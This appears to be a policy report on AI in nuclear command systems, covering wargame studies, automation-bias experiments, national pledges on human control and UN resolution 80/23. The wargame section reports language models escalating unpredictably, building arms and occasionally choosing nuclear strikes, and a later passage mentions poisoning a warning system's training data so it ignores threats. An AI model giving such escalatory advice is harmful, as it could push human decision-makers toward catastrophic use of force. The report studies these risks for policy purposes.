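Concern about language models in wargames first arose over models that developers have since replaced. In July 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) cites that report as a reason for its experiment.

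Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, with a copy of the same language model running each country and choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. They ran the experiment with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated to some degree, often in sudden and hard-to-predict ways, and most did so even when there was no conflict at the start. The models tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers reported one model, GPT-4-Base, separately because it lacked the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. They also cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results.

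*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people, as few later studies have done. National-security experts and simulated players faced the same crisis between the United States and China, with two rounds of decisions and no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between players or only state a team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reflect differences in the players' backgrounds. A planner who used the models to rehearse a crisis would therefore miss some of the disagreement in a real cabinet.

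Newer models reason at much greater length, but the unpredictability that Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 persisted in the 2026 benchmark. Average aggression is harder to compare over time because each team used different scenarios and rules.

### Do people follow bad advice?

Escalatory advice is dangerous only if somebody acts on it. Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people follow such recommendations, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

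The estimated rate at which people switched their answers after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge encourages over-trust and more knowledge corrects it. Switching is an imperfect measure of over-trust, because a person who switches to a correct answer has used the advice well.

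Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In rounds where participants could check the answer against a picture guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. In trials with wrong advice alone, and after adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

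This modestly supports the Political Declaration's measure on training. Cadets study military decision-making and AI, and they were more likely to follow advice if the researchers described its source as well tested. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of training, and the public had taken the test three years before the cadets. It also measured only how often people accepted wrong advice, not how often they would miss a danger because the software had not flagged it, which is the more worrying error in early warning. People who had a few seconds to label a picture may also behave differently from a general who has ten minutes to advise on a nuclear attack.

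### From simulated games to real command systems

Real nuclear crises are too rare to show how an AI product would behave in one, but wargames between models can reveal that it gives unstable answers, reacts badly to deadlines or behaves differently in another language. A defence ministry could use such results to reject the product or limit its use.

The games cannot show how likely nuclear war is. They used general-purpose commercial models, involved no secret intelligence or real consequences, and usually had no person making the final choice. Jensen and colleagues note that a model given its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the base model, and they recommend testing each such system separately. Governments publish too little about their command systems for outsiders to know whether a language model would advise anyone in a nuclear crisis. Much of the AI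 in early warning would recognise images and signals, and games between language models provide no evidence about its error rate.

A more informative experiment would give the same crisis to two groups of experienced officers, one with an AI adviser and one without, and compare their decisions. Neither the comparison by Lamparth and colleagues nor the aircraft test does this. Until someone runs such an experiment, the games are good evidence that some models give bad advice but weak evidence about what a government would do with that advice.

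### The case that AI could lower the risk

People also make mistakes in a crisis. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The crew might not have fired if they had trusted the system more.

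Better software could make warnings much more useful. In the illustrative crisis above, cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% raised the chance that an alarm was genuine from about 50% to 91%. With one-tenth as many false alarms, there would also be fewer occasions for a disastrous decision. With 99% detection, the absence of an alarm would reduce the estimated chance of attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000, which could persuade a nervous leader to leave the bombers on the ground.

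AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If software cut the time needed to assess a possible attack from ten minutes to two, a leader could have eight more minutes to check the evidence or telephone the other side. Her government would decide whether to use the time this way or plan to respond eight minutes sooner, and fear of a fast-moving enemy might lead it to choose the faster response.

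Some uses of military AI would reduce the pressure to act quickly. With software that reroutes messages around damaged links, a leader could be confident that her orders would still reach the submarines after an attack, so she would have less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Better tracking could also sometimes calm a crisis by showing that a rival's mobile missile launchers were still in their garages. But the same tracking would help an attacker find those launchers, so the rival might become more afraid of being attacked.

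The argument that machines would be calmer advisers is less convincing. Rivera and colleagues mention the view that AI decides less emotionally than people, but also cite research in which heavily computerised wargames led to nuclear use more often. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model may lack this restraint. Some evidence does support the argument. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one of Payne's scenarios, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. But the model's behaviour under deadlines makes this result hard to rely on.

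The case for AI is strongest for narrow tasks that engineers can test against known results, such as recognising a space launch or finding a working communication link. It is much weaker for judging what a rival intends, because nobody has a reliable set of correct answers for training or testing the software.

Good software will help only if people use it properly. In the aircraft experiment, cadets and members of the public each failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, although some may have been confident in their first answer. A warning crew that did the same might ignore a correct all-clear. The Political Declaration's measure on training covers automation bias but not the opposite error of rejecting correct advice, so a ministry wanting the benefits would have to train its crews to accept an all-clear as well as to question an alarm.

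## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, the United Kingdom, France, China and India) have publicly accepted that people should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Searches found no equivalent pledge by Russia, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. The pledges differ in how much of the nuclear command system they cover. None of the nine voted for General Assembly resolution 80/23, which calls for human control over nuclear command systems as a whole.

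### The wide formula and the narrow formula

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the widest promise, in their working paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They repeated it on 31 October 2025 in a joint statement to the UN's First Committee (France's *Explanation of vote*, 2025). They commit to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. The Seoul summit adopted almost the same words in 2024.

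At their meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The preamble to UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes this wording.

Suppose a government let software identify an attack, recommend a response and, once the president agreed, choose the targets, send the codes and fire the missiles. That government would keep the narrow promise that a person makes the decision, but break the wide one that people also take part in the steps before and after it.

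The narrow formula also doesn't specify which person decides, or when. A president could delegate the decision to a submarine captain, and a human would still be making it. She could even decide in peacetime, by switching on a device that would fire if it detected nuclear explosions at home and lost contact with the capital. Her lawyers could argue that a human had made the decision, only earlier. That argument would be much harder under the wide formula, which also requires people to be involved in carrying out the decision.

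The United States has accepted both formulas, and its affirmation with China did not replace its earlier promise. The Trump administration joined the 2025 statement, so the wide formula survived the change of government that ended the meetings under the Political Declaration. This is modest evidence that a non-binding promise can last, although this one matched existing American policy and required no change from the new administration.

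### American law

Congress also declared, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The safeguards it named include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

The act therefore covers transmitting and executing an order, which the affirmation with China leaves out. It does not cover early warning. It is also a statement of policy, so it creates no offence and sets no test that a new system must pass. A later Congress could repeal it without consulting anyone abroad.

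### India, and the four states without a pledge

India made its pledge on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament who spoke for India in the First Committee, acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and endorsed the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, News India Times reported. This is the narrow formula, and India did not describe its own procedures. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep such close control of the weapons. India therefore gives up little for now by making this promise.

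India also repeated its long-standing call for states to take nuclear weapons off high alert. Doing so could do more than the sentence on AI to prevent a launch based on a false warning, because a government whose missiles need several hours of preparation cannot fire them within minutes of an alarm.

Russia's delegate told the First Committee in October 2025 that states had no shared definition of human control, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatically generated record. He did not explain how Russia keeps people in control. Pakistan has come closest to a pledge by endorsing the A Coruña text, whose paragraph on decision support covers military AI in general. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it would be hard for it to publish rules for commanding them.

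North Korea is the most worrying case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not rule out letting a machine launch that strike, though "automatic" may only mean that officers would act on standing orders. At the same 2025 meeting, North Korea's delegate described his country's nuclear status as permanent and did not mention AI.

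| State | Public commitment | Scope | Vote on resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 working paper; 2024 affirmation with China; act of Congress; 2025 joint statement | Wide | Against |
| France and United Kingdom | 2022 working paper; 2025 joint statement | Wide | Against |
| China | 2024 affirmation with the United States | Narrow | Abstained |
| India | 2026 statement to the First Committee | Narrow | Abstained |
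| Pakistan | No nuclear pledge found; endorsed the general text from A Coruña | None | Abstained |
| Russia, Israel and North Korea | No pledge found | None | Against |

### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consulting other governments on the resolution in July 2025. In October, it submitted the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, according to the United Nations. Mexico's delegate told the committee that the text would cost nothing and would not set up a new process. The draft has nine preambular paragraphs giving reasons and four operative paragraphs setting out what the Assembly wants done.

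In the first three preambular paragraphs, the Assembly treats the subject as part of nuclear disarmament. It reaffirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons would guarantee that nobody uses them. It recalls that its special session on disarmament called on states to consider ways of preventing nuclear war, and adds that reducing risk is urgent but no substitute for disarmament. In the fourth paragraph, it notes the growing military use of AI and its own 2024 resolution on the topic.

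The fifth expresses concern that AI-driven decision-making could weaken human control, distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to respond, especially when deciding whether to launch. The sixth covers technical faults that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use, including malfunctions, intrusion by outsiders, bias and false outputs.

Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the sixth paragraph. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to mix ordinary digital weaknesses with AI-specific ones, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Egypt also voted for the resolution, but its delegate objected to the title's reference to "possible" risks, saying the risks were "real".

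In the seventh paragraph, the Assembly takes note of the US–China affirmation and urges other states to make similar declarations. In the eighth, it notes the wide formula but attributes it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had joined them in 2022. In the ninth, on the benefits of AI, it mentions AI that could help verify disarmament and asks that any AI related to nuclear weapons contribute to reducing risk, but it does not mention more accurate early warning.

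Operative paragraph 1 demands that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, whether or not they use AI. This third formula is broader than either pledge. It applies to every part of NC3, including satellites and radio links, and has no qualifier such as "critical" for governments to interpret.

Its requirements may be less strict, though, because an officer who supervises a program and can switch it off arguably has control and oversight of it, even if he never checks its results. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that states have yet to settle what human control means, what qualifies as oversight, and how anyone can be accountable when so much is secret. They also warn that an enemy who corrupted a warning system's training data could make the system ignore particular threats,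 and that the fault might stay hidden until a crisis. The definition matters here because an officer who watched the system's screen every day in peacetime would notice nothing wrong.

Operative paragraph 2, the most demanding for governments, urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to adopt and publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control over any nuclear command system that contains AI. The policies should also state that such systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. Governments should then voluntarily inform relevant forums, as far as national security allows. "Operationalizing" human control would require actual procedures as well as a public statement.

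The paragraph is ambiguous about which states it covers. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, "nuclear-weapon State" means only the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. On that reading, the request to publish policies, unlike the demand in paragraph 1, would not apply to India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

In paragraph 3, the Assembly stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures. It leaves that work to existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings, without naming a particular body or setting a date. Switzerland's delegate regretted that the text was not more concrete about this follow-up. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session.

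### Why three governments that promise human control voted no

The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but the joint explanation that followed it is dated 31 October. The eight opponents were Argentina, Burundi and six nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The same eight states voted against it, joined by the Central African Republic.

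The only reason France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave in their joint statement was that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications. They restated the wide formula in the next sentence.

The three governments' complaint is fair, because the ninth paragraph omits better early warning, the benefit that matters most to a nuclear-armed state. But other governments had the same complaint and did not vote no. Australia wanted more on the opportunities and Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, yet both voted yes. Japan cited the balance between risks and opportunities when it abstained. The stated reason therefore explains why the three governments did not support the resolution, but not why they voted against it rather than abstaining.

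Mennesson and Harjani think, more convincingly, that the nuclear-armed states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. In the joint statement the three governments describe what they choose to do, whereas in the resolution the Assembly demands it of them and asks them to publish how they do it. A government could sincerely intend to keep people in control and still refuse to explain its procedures to 192 other governments, including its enemies.

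The other votes by France and the United Kingdom support this reading. Neither opposed the broader resolution on military AI in 2025, and both later endorsed the A Coruña text, so they were willing to discuss AI at the UN and elsewhere but objected when the subject was nuclear command. The United States opposed both resolutions. Its delegate told the committee on 3 November that what held up nuclear disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements", and blamed China and Russia for not engaging in arms control.

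The votes of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies on the resolution show how unwilling these states are to answer to the Assembly, but are poor evidence that they intend to automate a launch. On the day of the vote, three of the opponents repeated a promise that is stricter in some respects than the resolution. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, a commentary for disarmament campaigners, wrote that the votes signalled "grave danger", which reads too much into them.

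Softer wording might not have persuaded the nuclear-weapon states. Egypt's delegate regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of the draft's ambition to seek agreement, and that those states had still "elected to turn their back".

### Russia, China, India and Pakistan on the resolution

Russia's delegate called the initiative "premature" and said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the wider subject of strategic stability, a balance in which no side has a reason to strike first. He wanted the discussion held primarily among states with nuclear weapons. He also argued that without agreed definitions of AI and human control, any commitments would be open to many interpretations.

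He was right about the definitions, since it is unclear what "oversight" and "critical" mean. But paragraph 3 calls for the common understandings he said were missing, so his objection is as much a reason to start work as to wait. The case for talks among nuclear-armed states is stronger, because only they know how their systems work. Those talks could take place alongside a debate in the Assembly, where other states could explain what they expect.

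China, India and Pakistan abstained. According to Mennesson and Harjani, China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states. The day before the vote, speaking about a different resolution, China's delegate objected to uniform standards for nuclear transparency and said each country should take transparency measures voluntarily, according to its own conditions. That view may also help explain China's abstention, since a government that holds it would probably dislike a request to publish its nuclear command policies.

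Pakistan argued that the resolution overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. It also said the text missed the dangers that uses of AI outside NC3 pose to nuclear stability. Before the committee acted, India explained its votes on several other nuclear texts but not on this one, and searches found no later explanation. India's 2026 statement suggests that it did not object to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

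### The 2026 session and the failed review conference

Paragraph 4 guaranteed the subject a place on the agenda but did not guarantee a new resolution. AI in nuclear command featured prominently in the First Committee's debate on nuclear weapons in October 2026, and India made its pledge there. Searches found no draft resolution or vote on AI in NC3 from the 2026 session. If the sponsors did not submit a text, the 2025 resolution remains the Assembly's latest position, and the sponsors missed a chance to add detail to it or win over some of the 44 abstainers.

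The five nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could more naturally have agreed on wording at its review conference, but the conference ended without consensus in May 2026. It is unclear whether any of its draft documents mentioned AI, and states did not adopt any such language as part of an agreed outcome. Before the conference, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that military AI might not come up directly, according to Citizen Portal. That account is weak evidence because it appears to be an automated summary.

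The First Committee later approved a resolution led by Japan that noted the conference's failure and called on nuclear-weapon states to fulfil their disarmament obligations. Jiji Press reported 150 votes in favour, seven against and 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, while the United States and France abstained. Since the five powers were divided even on this text, a joint statement from all of them on AI seems unlikely in the near future. For now, only three allies have made the 2022 pledge, and China has made its pledge in a bilateral statement with a president who has since left office.

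### The pledges against five nuclear dangers

The table applies the two formulas and resolution 80/23 to the five ways AI could make nuclear use more likely in a crisis.

| Danger | Narrow formula: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Wide formula: actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions | Resolution 80/23: human control and oversight of NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False or misread warning | Not covered; a person decides on false information | Covered if the government considers the warning step "critical" | Covered, though supervision of the system may be enough |
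| Less time to decide | Not covered; no minimum time | Not covered; people may be involved but rushed | A concern in the preamble, with no specific remedy |
| Autonomous vehicle near nuclear forces | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Better tracking of submarines and mobile missiles | Tracking not covered; fully automated retaliation by the threatened state probably ruled out | Tracking for conventional attack not covered; automated retaliation ruled out | Tracking for conventional attack not covered; automated retaliation ruled out |
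| Escalatory advice from software | Not covered; a person may accept the advice | Covered if the advice is "critical" to informing the decision | Covered if the adviser is part of NC3 |

None of the commitments covers the uncrewed boat or the tracking software, because both belong to conventional operations. A state could therefore honour all three texts and still convince its rival that a surprise attack was coming. Pakistan identified this gap, though it may also have had other motives for abstaining.

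Time pressure is a gap for a different reason. The texts concern who acts, so a leader with three minutes to decide is formally as much in control as one with thirty. Resolution 80/23 does mention the problem in its preamble. But a rule to give leaders more time would have to set a minimum period for assessment or keep weapons at a lower state of readiness, and no nuclear-armed state has promised either in these pledges.

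The wide formula works best for warning and advice. But a government could claim to have kept its promise even if an officer only copied a language model's options into a leader's briefing, because he would still be involved in informing her decision. A stricter version would require that the officer compare the options with a separate assessment and have enough time to do so.

The narrow formula covers none of the five dangers directly, but it usefully rules out the simplest disaster, in which software starts a nuclear war that no person chose. It would also discourage a government that feared losing its missiles from automating its retaliation, unless that government used the loophole for decisions made in advance.

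### Is the promise too cheap to matter?

A sceptic would say that these governments have promised not to do something they never wanted to do. Few leaders would willingly let a program control their nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States call their commitment long-standing, and India has shown little interest in automation. Without the pledges, the same people would probably still be in charge of these weapons. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a government keeps such a promise.

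This is largely right about the states that have made pledges, most of which gave up little by doing so. It is less convincing about nuclear-armed states in general. A weak state that fears a first strike has a motive to automate its retaliation, and North Korea's law shows that at least one government finds this attractive in some form. A clear promise of human control would require such a state to give up an option it might want.

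Supporters answer that a promise can be a useful baseline even if it is easy to make. Mennesson and Harjani describe resolution 80/23 as a first stepping stone, which gives later talks a common reference on a subject that nuclear-armed states have been reluctant to discuss. Australia's delegate said the resolution sent "an important demand signal" about human control. Once a president has promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, foreign diplomats can reasonably ask how the promise applies to software that informs that decision. Defence ministry officials can also cite the promise when a contractor offers a faster system. ORF notes that Chinese strategic experts have warned against relying too heavily on AI, so a wider promise might find some support in Beijing.

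The record only partly supports this argument. Between 2022 and 2026, the number of nuclear-armed states with a pledge rose from three to five, but China and India both chose the narrow formula. If states were building on the baseline, the later promises should have covered more of the chain, or the earlier ones should have become more precise. Perhaps China agreed only because the wording was narrow, since it had refused the wide formula in Seoul two months earlier. In that case, the Lima statement was a gain, because it added a government that would not otherwise have made a pledge.

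France, the United Kingdom and the United States have used the word "critical" since 2022, and their 2025 statement repeats it without defining it. As a next step, they could publish a list of the actions they mean by it, at least in general terms. They could do this without the agreement of China or the Assembly.

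## Do non-binding commitments change what states do?

Non-binding commitments sometimes change what states do, but less often than the number of kept promises suggests, because governments tend to promise what they already do or were about to do. The United States, for example, could keep most of the Political Declaration by following existing Pentagon policy. Scholars have debated this problem since the 1990s, mostly using evidence from treaties. Four earlier pledges, on nuclear weapons, satellites and hacking, show how promises without legal force have fared.

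### How a promise without legal force could work

A declaration can help states coordinate when they need a common rule and don't much mind which one. Suppose two navies want their uncrewed boats to signal when they lose radio contact. Once both navies have agreed on a pattern of lights, neither gains by using another. In *International Soft Law*, Guzman and Meyer (2010) call such a rule a focal point and argue that in these simple cases any method of choosing one will produce compliance.

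A public promise also puts a government's reputation at stake. If it breaks its word, other states may refuse to make later deals with it, retaliate or stop keeping their own commitments. Guzman and Meyer expect these penalties to be smaller for a broken declaration than for a broken treaty, and think this is one reason governments choose declarations. Retaliation and lost trust hurt both sides, so if some breaches seem likely, states may prefer a promise they can break without ruining the relationship.

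SALT II, a 1979 US–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, is an example of a promise on the border between law and politics. The United States never ratified it. President Reagan's administration announced in 1982 that it would not try to, but Reagan said he would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Both countries kept to them on that basis for several years.

Officials can use a declaration in arguments at home. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how people with a minority view in their own country cite international norms to strengthen their case. A test engineer whose superiors want to skip the winter trials of a drone detector could point out that the minister has publicly promised rigorous testing.

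The engineer is in a stronger position if the ministry has turned the promise into an order. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments have too little time to recalculate the costs and benefits of every rule, so their staff normally follow the rules they have. An official who wants to break one has to persuade the others. The paper is about binding treaties, but this argument depends more on office routine than on law. Another of its arguments, that states feel obliged to obey treaties because they are law, does not apply to declarations.

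Finally, a declaration may lead to stricter rules. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a loose agreement can be a first step towards treating a problem more seriously. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states choose softer forms when these solve their problem better than a strict treaty would. AI is a plausible case, because a testing rule written for today's software may make little sense in five years. Guzman and Meyer point out that a state can easily abandon an outdated soft rule and push others towards a better one, but the same flexibility makes good rules easy to abandon.

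Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a successful norm into three stages. First, campaigners and a few governments persuade others to adopt it. Many states then imitate the early adopters, partly to gain approval, and eventually people stop debating the norm. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the following twenty years. Rapid spread rarely starts before about a third of states have adopted a norm.

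The Seoul Blueprint had 63 endorsing states, almost a third of the UN's members. Support then fell instead of spreading faster. At the next REAIM summit, 35 states endorsed the new text, and the total had reached 45 by July 2026. One possible reason is that some states are what Finnemore and Sikkink call "critical", meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread quickly in 1997 although the United States stayed out, and it could save lives in Mozambique whether or not the United States joined. But a norm of human control over nuclear weapons gives South Korea little protection if North Korea ignores it.

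Finnemore and Sikkink also suggest looking for evidence of a norm in the excuses governments make. The United States showed that it recognised a norm against mines when it explained why it still needed them in Korea. By this test, a norm of human control over nuclear use already exists among some nuclear-armed states, since France, the United Kingdom and the United States restated their pledge when they explained their votes against resolution 80/23. But an excuse is evidence that a government cares about its image, and that concern may not be enough to change its behaviour.

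### The selection problem

Chayes and Chayes assume that states generally keep their agreements, and admit that nobody can prove this with statistics. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply but argue that we can learn little from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts, finds very few, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

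Governments can choose commitments that are easy to keep, so Downs and colleagues judge an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. SALT II looks shallow by this measure. It limited launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%, and its limits closely matched what the United States and the Soviet Union were already planning to build. The fact that they observed it without ratification is therefore weaker evidence that non-binding commitments change what states do.

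Deeper agreements give states more reason to cheat, so they need a stronger threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut tariffs by 5%, threatening to suspend cooperation for two rounds after any cheating is enough to deter it. A larger cut needs a longer suspension, and even a permanent one cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions.

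Legal force does not by itself ensure compliance. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was binding and required real sacrifices, but governments broke it repeatedly. According to Downs and colleagues, two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan hid many of its breaches.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, examined the selection problem using an International Monetary Fund rule. Countries that accept Article VIII of the Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions with foreigners. In data for up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, countries that had accepted the article had restrictions in about 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

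Much of the change came before the countries signed, so signing may have had less effect than it appears to. The share with restrictions began to fall sharply about four years before signing, from 70% to 31%. The Fund encouraged this order by urging countries to sign once they had removed most of their restrictions. Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. After adjusting for influences that nobody can observe directly, such as a government's commitment to sound policy, she concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

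Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract states already willing to comply and also keep them complying later, when they are tempted to stop. They noted that von Stein's lower estimate of the effect was still 13 percentage points, compared with 27 in Simmons's original study, and that their own comparison of similar countries produced a result close to the original. They also questioned the meaning of early compliance, since a government that removes restrictions three years before signing may be doing so because it wants to sign.

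Simmons and Hopkins defend treaties well, but their argument supports declarations much less because it relies on ratification being difficult. To ratify a treaty, a government has to find enough political support to change its legal position, and then stakes its reputation on the result. They expect this to demand more of a government than announcing a policy. A defence minister can endorse a declaration on the last afternoon of a summit without asking parliament. An endorsement therefore reveals less about a government's intentions than ratification does, and breaking it would probably be less embarrassing.

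States can also comply fully with an agreement that doesn't achieve its purpose. Chayes and Chayes mention the international whaling convention, whose members kept within their agreed quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Is military AI a prisoner's dilemma?

Downs and colleagues concede that their argument loses its force if states mostly face problems in which they have little reason to cheat. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, thought governments were in a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does have a reason to cheat. He said in a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use.

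In the table, two states each choose whether to deploy a risky AI system or hold back. The first number is state A's payoff and the second is state B's, with higher numbers better. The numbers are illustrative.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by deploying whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B restrains and 1 instead of 0 if B deploys. The same is true for B, so both deploy and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by restraining. A promise of restraint by B makes no difference, even if A completely believes it, because A's best response to a restrained rival is still to deploy.

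States can escape this trap if cheating carries a penalty. In this game, a loss of reputation or trade worth more than 1 would make restraint the better choice for both. They may also escape it if they face the same choice every year and each would respond to the other's cheating by deploying permanently. Xinyuan Dai interprets evidence from Downs and colleagues as showing that fear of punishment helped some US–Soviet arms agreements hold, although the agreements had no formal enforcement provisions.

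But the other side has to notice the cheating. If a leader values each year's payoff at 80% of the previous year's, permanent mutual restraint is worth 15 to her in total. If she secretly deploys a system and her rival finds out after four years, she gets about 13.9, so she does better by keeping her word. If she can hide the system for five years, she gets about 15.1 and does better by cheating. Navies misstated the size of their ships in the 1920s, and software is much easier to hide than an aircraft carrier.

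The next table shows an assurance game, in which each state most wants both to restrain but fears being the only one.

| Assurance game | B restrains | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A deploys | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If *p* is the probability that B will restrain, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from deploying. Restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds.

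Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will show restraint. A's expected payoff is 2.4 from showing restraint and 2.6 from deploying, so it deploys. If a declaration by B raises A's estimate to 70%, the expected payoffs become 2.8 and 2.7, and A shows restraint. The declaration changes A's choice without anyone threatening A or changing its interests.

The declaration works only if A believes it, and A has reason to doubt it. Even if B intends to deploy, B is better off when A shows restraint (3 instead of 2), so B wants A to believe that B will show restraint, whatever B plans to do. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection to promises in such games in 1990. B could answer it with evidence that is hard to fake, such as a published order to its own forces or a cancelled programme.

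Governments may also have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs in the second table but thinks there is a 40% chance that B would deploy regardless of what A did. A then cannot put the chance of restraint above 60%, so it deploys, even though it would prefer that neither state did. Its behavior would look exactly like that of a state in a prisoner's dilemma. The fear Brekelmans described, of being limited while adversaries are not, occurs in both games. Telling which game a government is in would require knowing what it would do if it were certain that the others would hold back.

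### Which uses of AI resemble which game

For automated nuclear launch, most nuclear-armed states seem to be at worst in an assurance game, where each prefers to keep people in charge as long as its rivals do. If Russia keeps officers in charge of its missiles, the United States gains very little from software that could launch American ones, and it risks an accident. Many leaders would probably keep people in charge even if a rival did not. However, a weak state that fears a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation whatever others do.

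Fast targeting software fits the Dutch minister's description much better. An army that finds and strikes targets in minutes has a large advantage over one that takes hours, so it would want the software most if its enemy lacked it. The same goes for tracking submarines and mobile missiles. A navy that could follow its rival's missile submarines would hardly give this up because the rival had promised not to follow the navy's own.

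States often benefit from testing military AI regardless of how well their rivals test. For example, a government is better off with a missile-warning system that works. It may still need reminding to test, and a declaration that officials can cite would help. In wartime, however, a year of trials means a year without the system, so an army that fears falling behind may field it early.

Arranging contact between governments is mainly a coordination problem. Both sides need to know whom to call about a missing uncrewed boat and what signals it uses, and neither gains much from secretly changing these contacts or signals. A non-binding text could easily settle such details, though states might still lie during a call.

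Declarations should therefore work best where states have least to gain from breaking them. They can still help in such cases, because in an assurance game two cautious governments can end up deploying something that neither wants. The four comparison cases include some promises that are easy to keep and some that are hard.

### The presidential nuclear initiatives, 1991

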